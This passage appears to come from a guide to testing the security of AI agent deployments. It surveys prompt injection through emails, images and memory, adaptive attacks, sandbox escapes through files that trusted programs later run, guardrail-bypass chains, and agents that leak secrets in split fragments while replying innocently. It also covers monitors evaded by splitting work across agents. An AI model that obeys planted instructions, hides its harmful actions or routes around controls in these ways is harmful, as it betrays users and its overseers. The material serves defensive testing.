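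PORTICO begins with a written contract that lists the permissions the agent has at the start of the task and those it may request later. When the agent's request fits the contract, PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for that permission and that occasion. A trusted event, such as the software passing its tests, ends the permission. PORTICO then removes the handle from the options it shows the model and rejects any attempt to use it again.

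Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. The two performed identically until PORTICO withdrew the permissions. After that, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a permission, while the other version allowed all 10. In a separate scripted test, the version without withdrawal made all six forbidden changes and PORTICO made none.

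These numbers are small, but PORTICO's decisions follow fixed rules, so the experiment is good evidence that withdrawal works in the cases tried. It doesn't show how often agents misuse old permissions in ordinary work.

To run this test on the example, the tester has a supervisor give an employee temporary access to one billing ticket. The tester makes a change through the assistant, records the call, ends the task and submits the call again, first in the same conversation and then in a new one. If the gateway gave the code sandbox an access token for the task, the tester copies the token while it is valid and tries it after the task ends. The tester should also start a slow action just before the permission ends. PORTICO handled one request at a time in the experiments, and Santos-Grueiro warns that a system that handles simultaneous requests must check the handle again immediately before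 acting.

Withdrawing a permission doesn't remove what the model has already read. The billing ticket's text may stay in the conversation and appear in a later email to someone else. If the text is confidential, the orchestrator should start a new conversation when the task ends.

### Changes between a check and an action

A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw occurs when something changes after a program has checked it but before the program acts on it. This is an old problem in operating systems, but a language model can take several seconds to decide what to do, which leaves more time for a change.

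*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source web-browsing agents in nine artificial situations and on five real websites. In one situation, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks. Other pages move a button, cover it with an advertisement or let a login code expire.

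All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. Agents that identify a button by its place in the page's code often coped when the layout moved, while those that click at a position on the screen did not. Neither method helps when the button stays where it is and the price changes. (An expired login code mostly just stops the agent from finishing, so those cases say more about reliability than about security, unless an attacker wants to block the task.)

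Jiang and colleagues' remedy monitors the page while the model is deciding and checks for changes immediately before the agent acts. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and notifies the user. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, though a page that updates constantly could trigger many cancellations.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), an earlier study using GPT-4o, merged pairs of tool calls so that the check and the action ran as one step. With all its defences combined, the average gap between check and action fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The share of runs that contained a vulnerable sequence fell only from 12% to 8%, and the study's automatic detector found at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences.

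How much a shorter gap helps depends on why the record changes. If it changes at random about once an hour, the chance of a change during the gap falls from about 0.05% to 0.002%. An attacker who controls the record can change it repeatedly, or wait until the agent has read it, so shortening the gap may give much less protection. The gap closes completely only if the service that carries out the action checks the condition in the same step. For example, the ticket seller could accept an order only at the price stated in the order.

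A tester can find these flaws by pausing the system at the right moment instead of relying on lucky timing. Suppose the example's gateway shows the employee a reply and waits for approval before sending it. In a test copy of the system, the tester pauses the gateway after the approval, changes the customer's address in the ticket, and lets the gateway continue. The gateway should either send the reply to the address the employee approved or ask for approval again. The tester repeats the test, changing the reply's text and then its attachment.

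### Trust decisions that take effect too late

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder, because a folder from the internet can contain hostile code. In versions before 1.0.111, a flaw called CVE-2025-59536 allowed code from the project to run before the user accepted. Another flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed trust. Anthropic fixed the second flaw in version 2.0.65. The flaws have severity scores of 8.8 and 7.5 out of 10.

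Rashidi, who checked both entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, compares the code-execution flaw to a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Here, though, the program acted before the user decided, so nothing had to change after a check, and a user who answered "no" could already have lost the keys.

To test for this, the tester opens a project containing harmless marked code and leaves the question unanswered. No project code should run, no file should change, and no data should leave the computer. The tester then answers "no" and checks again. In the example assistant, the tester submits an action that needs approval and reads the secrets store's log while the action is waiting, because a gateway built for speed may fetch passwords or start programs before approval is given.

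### Files that trusted programs use later

An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still affect the host if a program outside uses files the agent wrote. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports ways around the restrictions of four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load, scan or treat as safe.

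The three researchers work for Pillar, a company that sells AI security, and their findings don't show how often attackers use such routes. But the same pattern appeared in four products from three companies, which suggests a common design mistake. TNW's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* advises buyers to ask what happens to the files an agent leaves behind and who runs them next.

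An escape test such as SandboxEscapeBench would miss this unless the test machine also ran the programs that normally use the agent's files. In the example, the code sandbox produces charts and spreadsheets. An employee may open them, a backup program may copy them, and the document index may take them in. The tester lists every place where the sandbox can write and finds out which outside programs read from each one. The tester then puts harmless files in those places, each designed to create a log entry if a program executes it, and lets the normal daily jobs run.

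Settings files need particular attention. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents changing the security settings of the user's code editor. In the experiments by Davidovich and colleagues, even the strictest policy let agents write to their own settings folders. That may be acceptable in a sandbox used for only one task, but on an employee's computer the agent's software would load any changes the next time it started.

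Zhong and colleagues propose a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can also see what each command changed and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so it was up to the user to reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, while asking the user fewer questions.

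This protects the host only if the user notices a harmful file before accepting it. Undoing a change also doesn't help once a program has read a password, so YoloFS can prompt for permission before an agent opens a sensitive file.

### What counts as crossing a boundary

Testers need to agree in advance on what counts as a security failure. For its hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, the Zero Day Initiative introduced a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. The rules, which Rashidi quotes, required contestants to exploit a flaw in the agent through something they controlled, such as a web page or a project, while the agent did a common kind of task. The rules excluded "model jailbreaks or prompt outputs that do not cross security boundaries", and any attack that needed "unsafe or permission-less modes".

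Under these rules, contestants earned nothing for getting a model to write something offensive, but an attack through a hostile web page could count if it led the agent across a security boundary. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three products. One flaw in Codex earned $40,000, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws the companies already knew about.

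The rule makes results easier to judge, because the organisers can check whether an attack reached something it should not have. But it leaves out failures that matter to owners. In 80 of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had switched on automatic approval, and a contest that excludes modes without permission prompts would probably leave out many of these cases. An agent that deletes the project it is working on may not cross a boundary either, since it has permission to change those files. A company that uses the contest's rule for its own tests should therefore also cover the modes its employees use and the outcomes it has forbidden.

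### Remedies and the policies they enforce

Another remedy is to check every tool call against a policy before carrying it out. According to Rashidi, a system called the Open Agent Passport cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, assuming nobody had compromised the system itself. A policy that refused every call would also score 0%, so the figure means little without the share of legitimate tasks that still succeed.

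All these controls depend on a correct policy. PORTICO, for instance, enforces its contract even if the contract gives the agent too much access. Rashidi found no study of an enforcement system that examined what happens when the policy is wrong, and argues that such errors may create at least as much risk as enforcement failures. Chen and Lin's results show that developers often write incomplete denylists, but not how often they make mistakes in permission policies. Those policies usually list what is allowed, so a typical error may be to allow too much.

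An evaluator should therefore test the policy separately from its enforcement. To test enforcement, the tester takes the policy as given and submits calls that it forbids. To test the policy, someone who didn't write it tries to cause one of the listed forbidden outcomes using only permitted calls. The evaluator should also check that ordinary work still succeeds, because users may disable protections that block it. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a Cursor user disabled the deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

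There is little evidence on whether an owner should spend more on permissions or on stronger isolation. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of running agents, published from 2023 to 2026, and sorted them into 17 categories, including isolation, access control and credential delegation. None of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control compared its method with one from the other group on a shared benchmark.

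That finding is plausible but needs some caution. Rashidi is the only author, the survey is a preprint, and the search for papers wasn't exhaustive. Rashidi checked the papers' main claims against their abstracts, which can lead to errors. For instance, the survey presents 69.0% to 98.6% as the range across different classes of bypass, when it is the range across different file operations. It also credits the range jointly to Chen and Lin and to Zhong and colleagues, though Zhong and colleagues didn't measure anything similar.

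The two types of control also stop partly different attacks. Putting the example's code sandbox in a virtual machine wouldn't stop the gateway from emailing a confidential document, and a check in the gateway wouldn't stop a program from exploiting the host's kernel. The controls overlap when an attack needs both a tool and a weakness in the sandbox. The company could measure the overlap by running the same attacks on four copies of the assistant: one with neither improvement, one with the virtual machine, one with the stricter gateway, and one with both.

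## Testing the system with hostile inputs

A customer may be able to misuse the example assistant with an email containing a prompt injection, without a stolen password or a flaw in the kernel. To find out how often such attacks work, testers try them through each channel that supplies the model's input.

### Where hostile text can enter

The example assistant has four input channels. It would have three more if the company let it browse the web, remember earlier conversations and work with other agents.

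| Channel | What arrives | Who can influence it | Does the employee see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User text | Typed requests and anything pasted into them | Employees, and whoever wrote the pasted text | Yes |
| Retrieved documents | Company documents, customers' emails | Staff and any customer | Rarely in full |
| Tool results | Ticket text, program output, error messages | Customers, authors of software libraries | Usually not |
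| Images | Screenshots and scans attached to emails | Any customer | Sometimes, though they may miss faint text |
| Web pages (if added) | Page text, including hidden parts | Anyone who can publish or comment on a page | Usually not |
| Stored memory (if added) | Notes from earlier conversations | Anyone whose text entered those conversations | Usually not |
| Messages from other agents (if added) | Requests and results | Anyone who can influence the other agent | Usually not |

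A tester who only types hostile requests into the chat page covers only the first row. An outsider usually has no account and has to use the routes in the other rows, where models seem to do worse. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. Attacks through outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks that the user typed in. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These figures are better for comparing the two routes than as absolute rates, because the same table gives an overall rate of 12.7%, while the contest's 62,000 successes are only 3.4% of all attempts. The table must therefore use a different count or average.

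Employees also can't guard a channel they never see, and the assistant's reply may not show that anything went wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran on this problem. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts, and at least once against each of the 13 models.

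A good result on one channel is weak evidence about another, even for the same model. In Gray Swan's contest, 16.2% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when it operated a computer through screenshots, compared with 8.9% when it called tools. VentureBeat reports a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If customers can attach screenshots to their emails, the company needs to test instructions in images as well as in text.

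Testers need to check stored memory in two stages. The contest's design doesn't cover this because each attack had to work in the agent's next turn. The tester plants an instruction in one conversation, ends that conversation, and gives the assistant an ordinary task in a new one. If employees share the memory, the second conversation should use a different employee's account. The tester records whether the assistant stored the instruction and whether it later acted on it, since a company could fix either problem without fixing the other.

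### One test from start to finish

The tester can adapt the earlier test of retrieved documents to find out whether a customer can get the assistant to change someone else's ticket. The legitimate task is again a summary, this time of the week's delivery complaints. The tester first runs this task several times with harmless emails and checks how often the summary includes every complaint. If the assistant often leaves some out, an attack may fail only because the assistant is too unreliable to carry out the attacker's instruction.

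The tester then plants the instruction in one customer's email and changes nothing else, so that any failure can be traced to the email channel. The system fails the test if another customer's ticket changes, which the tester checks in the ticket service's own record.

A model's reply is poor evidence of whether an attack succeeded. The model can quote a hostile instruction to warn about it, or obey the instruction and then report that all is well. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check for the harmful tool call and a language model to judge whether the reply concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. The reply was judged to conceal the action in only about half of these, which gives the published attack success rate of 8.5%. An owner who mainly wants to prevent the action should use the higher figure. Language models that grade attacks can also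 make mistakes or be manipulated, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked their successful attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

Some harm involves no tool call. For instance, a customer's email might cause the assistant to leave an urgent complaint out of the summary. The tester can still measure this by placing a known complaint among the emails and checking whether the summary includes it.

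After repeating the test with other tasks, forbidden outcomes and wordings, the tester can calculate the percentage of attempts that succeeded and the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The second percentage indicates how much of the system many determined attackers could eventually misuse, and it may be much higher than the first. In Gray Swan's contest, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, but participants found at least one working attack against it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%).

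An average across outcomes can also mislead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a hostile program. The average success rate was 57%, but the tasks varied widely in how often they succeeded and how much damage they would do. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, therefore recommends looking at each task separately.

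The tester keeps checking the summaries during the attacks, because a defence can stop every attack by making the assistant useless, as Yin's protective prompt did. The report should give the attack success rate and also how often the assistant completes ordinary tasks with and without the defence.

### Fixed attacks and adapted attacks

A fixed attack set is a list of hostile texts written before the test. It takes little effort to run and repeat, so it works well for checking that a software update hasn't brought back an old weakness. An adaptive attacker sees how the system responds and revises the attack. Real attackers can do this too, and defences that look excellent against a fixed set often fail against adaptive attacks.

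CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent comes across a planted instruction while doing an ordinary task. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded in 81%.

Both figures come from AgentDojo's office environment. The testers developed their attacks on a random sample of its tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back. The 81% is therefore the new attack's success rate on unfamiliar tasks, not the result of retrying each task until an attack worked. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which simulated travel booking, banking and workplace chat. An attacker might therefore succeed against the example assistant without knowing exactly how the company set it up.

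Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and AgentDojo's original attacks rarely work on new ones, but later research found the same gap between fixed and adapted attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from getting harmful answers. They used automated search, trained attack models and a contest with more than 500 participants. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest participants together succeeded in every scenario.

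*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap in tests of several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small model.

| What the attackers faced | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 11% | 81% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text (Nasr and colleagues) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |
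| Average of several defences on Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% |

The word "adaptive" covers attackers of very different strength. In the Qwen3-4B study, adapted attacks on three defences succeeded at most 50% of the time. Attacks by Nasr and colleagues had succeeded against the same three 71% to 96% of the time, though on other models. A test report should therefore include what the attacker could see and which model or people wrote the attacks.

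The source of a fixed set of attacks matters too. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same pattern. A company that tests a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one will therefore measure a low attack success rate even if its assistant is insecure.

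### A stronger attacker in 2026

By autumn 2026, even the attacks that people had written for Gray Swan's contest had nearly stopped working on the best models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that fewer than 1% of these attacks succeeded against recent Gemini models. They then built a stronger attacker to test whether the problem was solved.

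The attacker consists of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent gets up to 20 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, for a total of 320 attempts per scenario. In each attempt, the agent writes a hostile text and sees how the target responds. The agents share notes and can look at the best attempts so far. An attempt succeeds only if the target calls one particular tool with almost exactly the right details.

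The planted instructions mostly ask for something harmless. In one scenario, an assistant that books tutoring sessions also has a tool for recording blood pressure, and the attacker tries to get it to use that tool. The researchers chose such goals because a model might follow planted text and still refuse an obviously harmful action. Their results therefore show how often a model obeys a stranger, which is likely to be more often than a stranger could get it to do serious damage. (They also point out that an attacker can sometimes assemble harm from steps that each look innocent.)

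When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, the most resistant target was also Gemini 4 Argon. It held out in 87% of scenarios for the first 150 attempts and in 66% for all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 10%, and three models with publicly available weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) held out in 1% each. All the Gemini models ran without the additional defences that Google normally places around them.

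The result depended heavily on the attacker. When three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted for 150 attempts in every scenario. A tester with only those attackers would have reported a perfect score. When one of the weaker models could read the target's reasoning, it broke 8% of scenarios instead of none, so the example assistant shouldn't include its model's reasoning in anything it sends to customers.

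This attacker had an advantage over the customer in the example, who sees only the assistant's replies and would have to send hundreds of strange emails. But a customer could rent the same model, build a rough copy of the assistant and practise in private, where limits on incoming mail would not apply. CAISI's results suggest that attacks developed on one system can work on another.

### What repeated attempts add

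If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

The chance passes 50% at the 35th attempt. To keep it below 5% over 100 attempts, an owner would need a rate of about 0.05% per attempt. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting such a claim would take nearly 6,000 attempts without a failure.

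Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety, with many new models. Anthropic's cards give attack success rates for repeated attempts, which can be used to check this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports these rates for Opus 4.5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The table compares the measured rates with those the formula predicts from the first attempt's success rate.

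| Test | First attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

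The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, probably mainly because the first-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard cases, though rounding could explain part of the difference for the last two models. Suppose four of CAISI's five tasks had a 71% chance of success and the fifth had none. The average would be 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25, because the first four would almost certainly succeed by then and the fifth never would. The real rates were probably less tidy, but the effect is the same. At the extreme, an average of 2% could mean that attacks always succeed in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, in which case 100 attempts would break no more scenarios than one.

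A formula based on an attacker's early attempts would underestimate an attacker that learns from its successes. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any stored strategies from earlier work and broke 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts. It broke 95% when it could save a description of each successful strategy and use it in later scenarios.

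The defender can also make the outcome of one attempt affect the next, for instance by blocking a sender after the third suspicious email. This only helps if such a rule is in place and works, so the tester should include it in the test. The tester can give the attacker as many attempts as a real one would have and count the scenarios in which the system fails, rather than extrapolating from single attempts.

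The table also shows progress. In July 2026, Opus 5 had the lowest rate in Anthropic's comparison, at 2.0% within 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, had 16.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 2.3%, and these are a developer's figures for its own product. These comparisons didn't test Opus 5 against Kurakin and colleagues' attacker, so its 2.0% and Gemini 4 Argon's 34% don't show which model is more secure.

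### Defences that depend on the model

A model receives instructions and data as one sequence, so many developers try to mark which is which. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025) proposes a set of such markings. The orchestrator puts tags around every user request and tool result, and adds a standing instruction to treat everything inside the tags as untrusted. The tags can also carry a hash, a short code computed from the text, so that a program can detect later changes to the text.

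Neelou and colleagues write that the tags significantly reduce attack success, but they report no measurements. Spotlighting, a similar idea, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but over 95% of adapted ones. The tags lengthen the model's input only slightly and need no second model. However, Neelou and colleagues warn that small models may not follow the rules and that attacks in images may get around them.

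A model may correctly identify a sentence as a customer's from the tags and still treat acting on it as necessary to finish the employee's task. Many successful attacks encourage this mistake. The hash doesn't help either, because a hostile email that nobody has altered since it arrived still has a valid hash. A2AS includes one control that doesn't depend on the model. Its "behavior certificates" list what an agent may do, and a program enforces the list.

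Developers can also train the model to ignore planted instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) found that this made Gemini considerably more resistant without much effect on ordinary tasks, but warned that no model becomes immune. The company in the example couldn't train a model that it rents, but it could choose a more resistant one. Training against known attacks may not protect against new ones, as MetaSecAlign's rise from 2% to 96% shows.

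### Defences that depend on recognition

A filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. The company can add one without changing the assistant's model. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters, and their automated attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. In these tests, the attacker could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a customer sending emails could not. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless or unskilled attackers.

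VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 are more encouraging about added safeguards in general. On the graphical interface, the safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, though an attacker with that many attempts would still succeed more often than not.

Filters also raise false alarms. Many successful attacks read like ordinary business messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would block real customers' emails too. Nasr and colleagues found that filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences. In the example, a false alarm might leave a complaint unanswered, so the tester should run a few thousand genuine emails through the filter and count how many it blocks. A filter also delays every request, because it has to check the text before the assistant can start.

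MELON, another defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked, looks for suspicious behaviour instead of suspicious text. It runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool call again, the outside content probably caused it. Adapted attacks succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. The second run also adds computation to every task.

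### Defences that the program enforces

The orchestrator can also keep untrusted text away from decisions about actions. CaMeL, a design that Neelou and colleagues discuss, divides the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one. In the example, the privileged model would see only the employee's request and write a plan to find the week's complaints, summarise them and show the result. The quarantined model would read the emails but have no tools, and could only return text for the summary. An ordinary program would carry out the plan. A hostile email could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a step that changes a ticket.

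The best evidence for having a program enforce the rules comes from tests of simpler controls. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for protecting secrets against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each reply before the user received it, no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. A program can recognise a known secret fairly easily, but would have far more trouble deciding whether a reply reveals too much about another customer's complaint. The result therefore supports fixed checks where a precise rule exists, as does Yin's smaller experiment with a gate in front of high-risk actions.

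Neelou and colleagues object that designs like CaMeL add delay, use more tokens and force developers to restructure their software. They are promoting an alternative, but a second model and a planning step clearly do add overhead. A more basic difficulty is that some useful work depends on what the emails say. If an employee asks the assistant to do whatever each customer needs, nobody can write the plan before reading the emails. The company then has to limit the actions an email can lead to, for example by allowing a refund request but never the refund itself.

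Even a fixed plan needs values from untrusted text. If the plan is to reply to a customer and the quarantined model supplies the address, an attacker can try to substitute a different one. The program therefore needs a rule for each of these values, such as taking the address from the ticket. The tester checks these rules by replacing the quarantined model with a script that returns hostile values and observing what the program does with them.

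A company will probably use several of these defences together. A low overall rate won't show which of them is working, so the tester should record which one stopped each attack. If the tool gateway is stopping most attacks, as the gate did in Yin's experiment, the company shouldn't count on the model to make up for a mistake in the gateway.

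## Attacks that pass through several components

Someone testing one boundary usually assumes that the components on either side work correctly. A person testing the tool gateway, for example, checks whether an employee is allowed to send an email and assumes that the employee wanted to send it. If each component relies on a check that none of the others makes, an attack can pass through all of them even though each one works as designed.

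### One chain through the example

Suppose a customer sends the company an email with a planted instruction. An employee later asks the assistant to answer the week's complaints, and the reply to that customer includes a passage from a confidential document. The employee is allowed to read the document and to email the customer.

| Step | Separate test that passes | What the tester took for granted |
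|---|---|---|
| The index stores the customer's email | Only staff can search the index | Stored text can't harm whoever reads it |
| A search returns the email and the confidential document | The employee may read both | The model will keep them apart |
| The model proposes a reply that quotes the document | The model resists 98% of planted instructions | The gateway will stop the other 2% |
| The gateway accepts the call | The employee may email this customer | The employee wanted this text sent |
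| The gateway fetches the mail password and sends the reply | The secrets store and the network permit both connections | The gateway sends only what it should |

A second control reduces the risk only if it checks for whatever got past the first. The gateway has no rule forbidding this call, so it accepts the call every time, and the true rate stays at the first control's failure rate of 0.02, or one attack in 50. Multiplying the two controls' failure rates would underestimate the risk. If the gateway wrongly accepts 1% of forbidden calls, the product is 0.02 × 0.01, or one attack in 5,000.

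Real products have failed in the same way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. The app let text from a hostile document or website enter its stored memory, trusted that memory as a record of the user's preferences, and could load images from any server. Together, these permissions let an attacker receive all of the user's later conversations. The paper analyses 11 attacks on real products. Each violated at least two established security principles, and in all 11, data went somewhere it shouldn't have. The researchers chose which attacks to include, so the sample doesn't show how common attacks of this kind are.

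Attack chains also seem to be getting longer. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) sorts known prompt-injection incidents by number of stages and finds that they grew from two stages to as many as five. Three of 12 incidents from 2024 included lateral movement.

### Why separate passes don't add up

This problem is older than language models. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) notes that software engineers have long studied features that work correctly alone but conflict when combined.

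*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden outcome separately may be able to reach it together, if the outcome requires an ability from each. For example, one agent might be able to read confidential documents and the other to email customers. Neither can leak a document alone, but together they can. A map of which components can connect doesn't reveal this danger, because the leak depends on having both abilities at once.

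The paper concludes that checking components individually gives no formal guarantee about the whole system. That is true when each check covers only the component's own behaviour. Testers can learn more about the whole system by writing down each test's assumptions, as in the last column of the table, and testing those too, but they will still miss any assumption that nobody thought to write down.

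Monitoring has a similar weakness. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that agents can divide a forbidden computation so that each agent's monitor sees only a harmless piece. A monitor that read every agent's input could see the whole computation, but that access may not be available when the agents belong to different companies.

### Searching for combinations

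The 2024 survey *SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* collects known attacks on models, software and hardware. It groups them by the stages in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and by the access each attack requires.

The survey's most useful point for testers is that one weakness can supply the access that another attack needs. For example, a known attack spreads misinformation by adding false documents to a system's document store. A database flaw in LangChain, a framework for building orchestrators, could let outsiders add these documents even if they haven't been given write access. The survey describes four such combinations based on published attacks and discusses several new ones without testing them. It also calls for severity scores that take combinations into account.

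Much of the same team then built a program to search for combinations. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, give the program three inputs:

- the pipeline, meaning the system's components and how they connect;
- the attacker's goal, which may be to violate confidentiality, integrity, availability or authorization, or to get harmful output;
- the attacker's capability, which ranges from sending queries, through control of some components, to access to the hardware.

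The program draws on a catalogue of 100 papers about attacks on models, 100 published flaws in AI software, and an unstated number of hardware weaknesses. A language model first proposes a sequence of weakness types that suits the goal and the attacker. The program then tries specific weaknesses that fit the pipeline, and the model uses any failures to choose alternatives. Finally, the program assembles complete chains and tests them on the pipeline until one works or time runs out. A chain may begin with a step that gives the attacker more access.

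The main demonstration uses a system with three parts. A query enhancer rewrites the user's request, a guardrail model blocks harmful requests, and a third model writes the answer. The attacker can send requests and run programs on the same physical machine, but has no administrator rights.

The attack first exploits a software flaw to crash the enhancer. Because the enhancer is optional, the system continues without it. A memory fault then alters the guardrail's copy of the request, so the guardrail approves the request, but the third model receives the original. The request also contains text designed to overcome that model's own refusal to answer.

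Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the chain succeeds 57% to 77% of the time, depending on what the fault changes. One of their calculations is:

0.973 (the fault occurs) × 0.94 (the guardrail approves) × 0.82 (the model answers) ≈ 0.75

The second and third figures are the paper's own measurements, but the first comes from research on other systems. The calculation leaves out the chance that the crash fails, and it assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the next. The result is therefore an estimate of what the chain might achieve, not a count of complete attacks. The paper's abstract also mentions an attack that sends users' data to a malicious application, but the paper reports no measurements for it. The paper also doesn't report how many combinations the program tried, so it offers little evidence of how well the search works.

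The demonstration still suggests two tests for the example assistant. If the company adds a filter for incoming emails, the tester should switch it off and see whether the orchestrator stops or continues without it. The tester should also check that the filter and the model receive the same text, since the filter gives no protection if it checks one version and the model reads another.

### Judging leaks by network traffic

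An attack chain can end with a leak that leaves no sign in the assistant's reply. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (*Silent Egress*, 2026) therefore recorded what reached a server standing in for the attacker's. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and could make web requests. In each test, the user asked it to summarize a web page. The agent automatically loaded a preview of the page, which contained a planted instruction to send out a secret from the model's input.

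The researchers put the instruction in one of four parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret in one request or in four fragments. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

At least one request reached the attacker's server in 423 runs (88.1%). In 95% of these, the reply looked harmless, so a tester who read only the replies would have noticed about 21 attacks and reported a success rate of 4% instead of 88%. In 120 runs with harmless pages, nothing reached the server.

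Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. A request got out in 238 of 240 runs when the agent had to send the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when it had to split it. But the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26.3% of the split runs, compared with 96.7% of the others. Searching each request for the complete secret would therefore miss many leaks, so a tester should combine all the traffic from a run before searching. (The paper gives an even lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests together. By its own definition, that figure can't be lower than the one for the first request alone.)

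Lan and colleagues also compared defences, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
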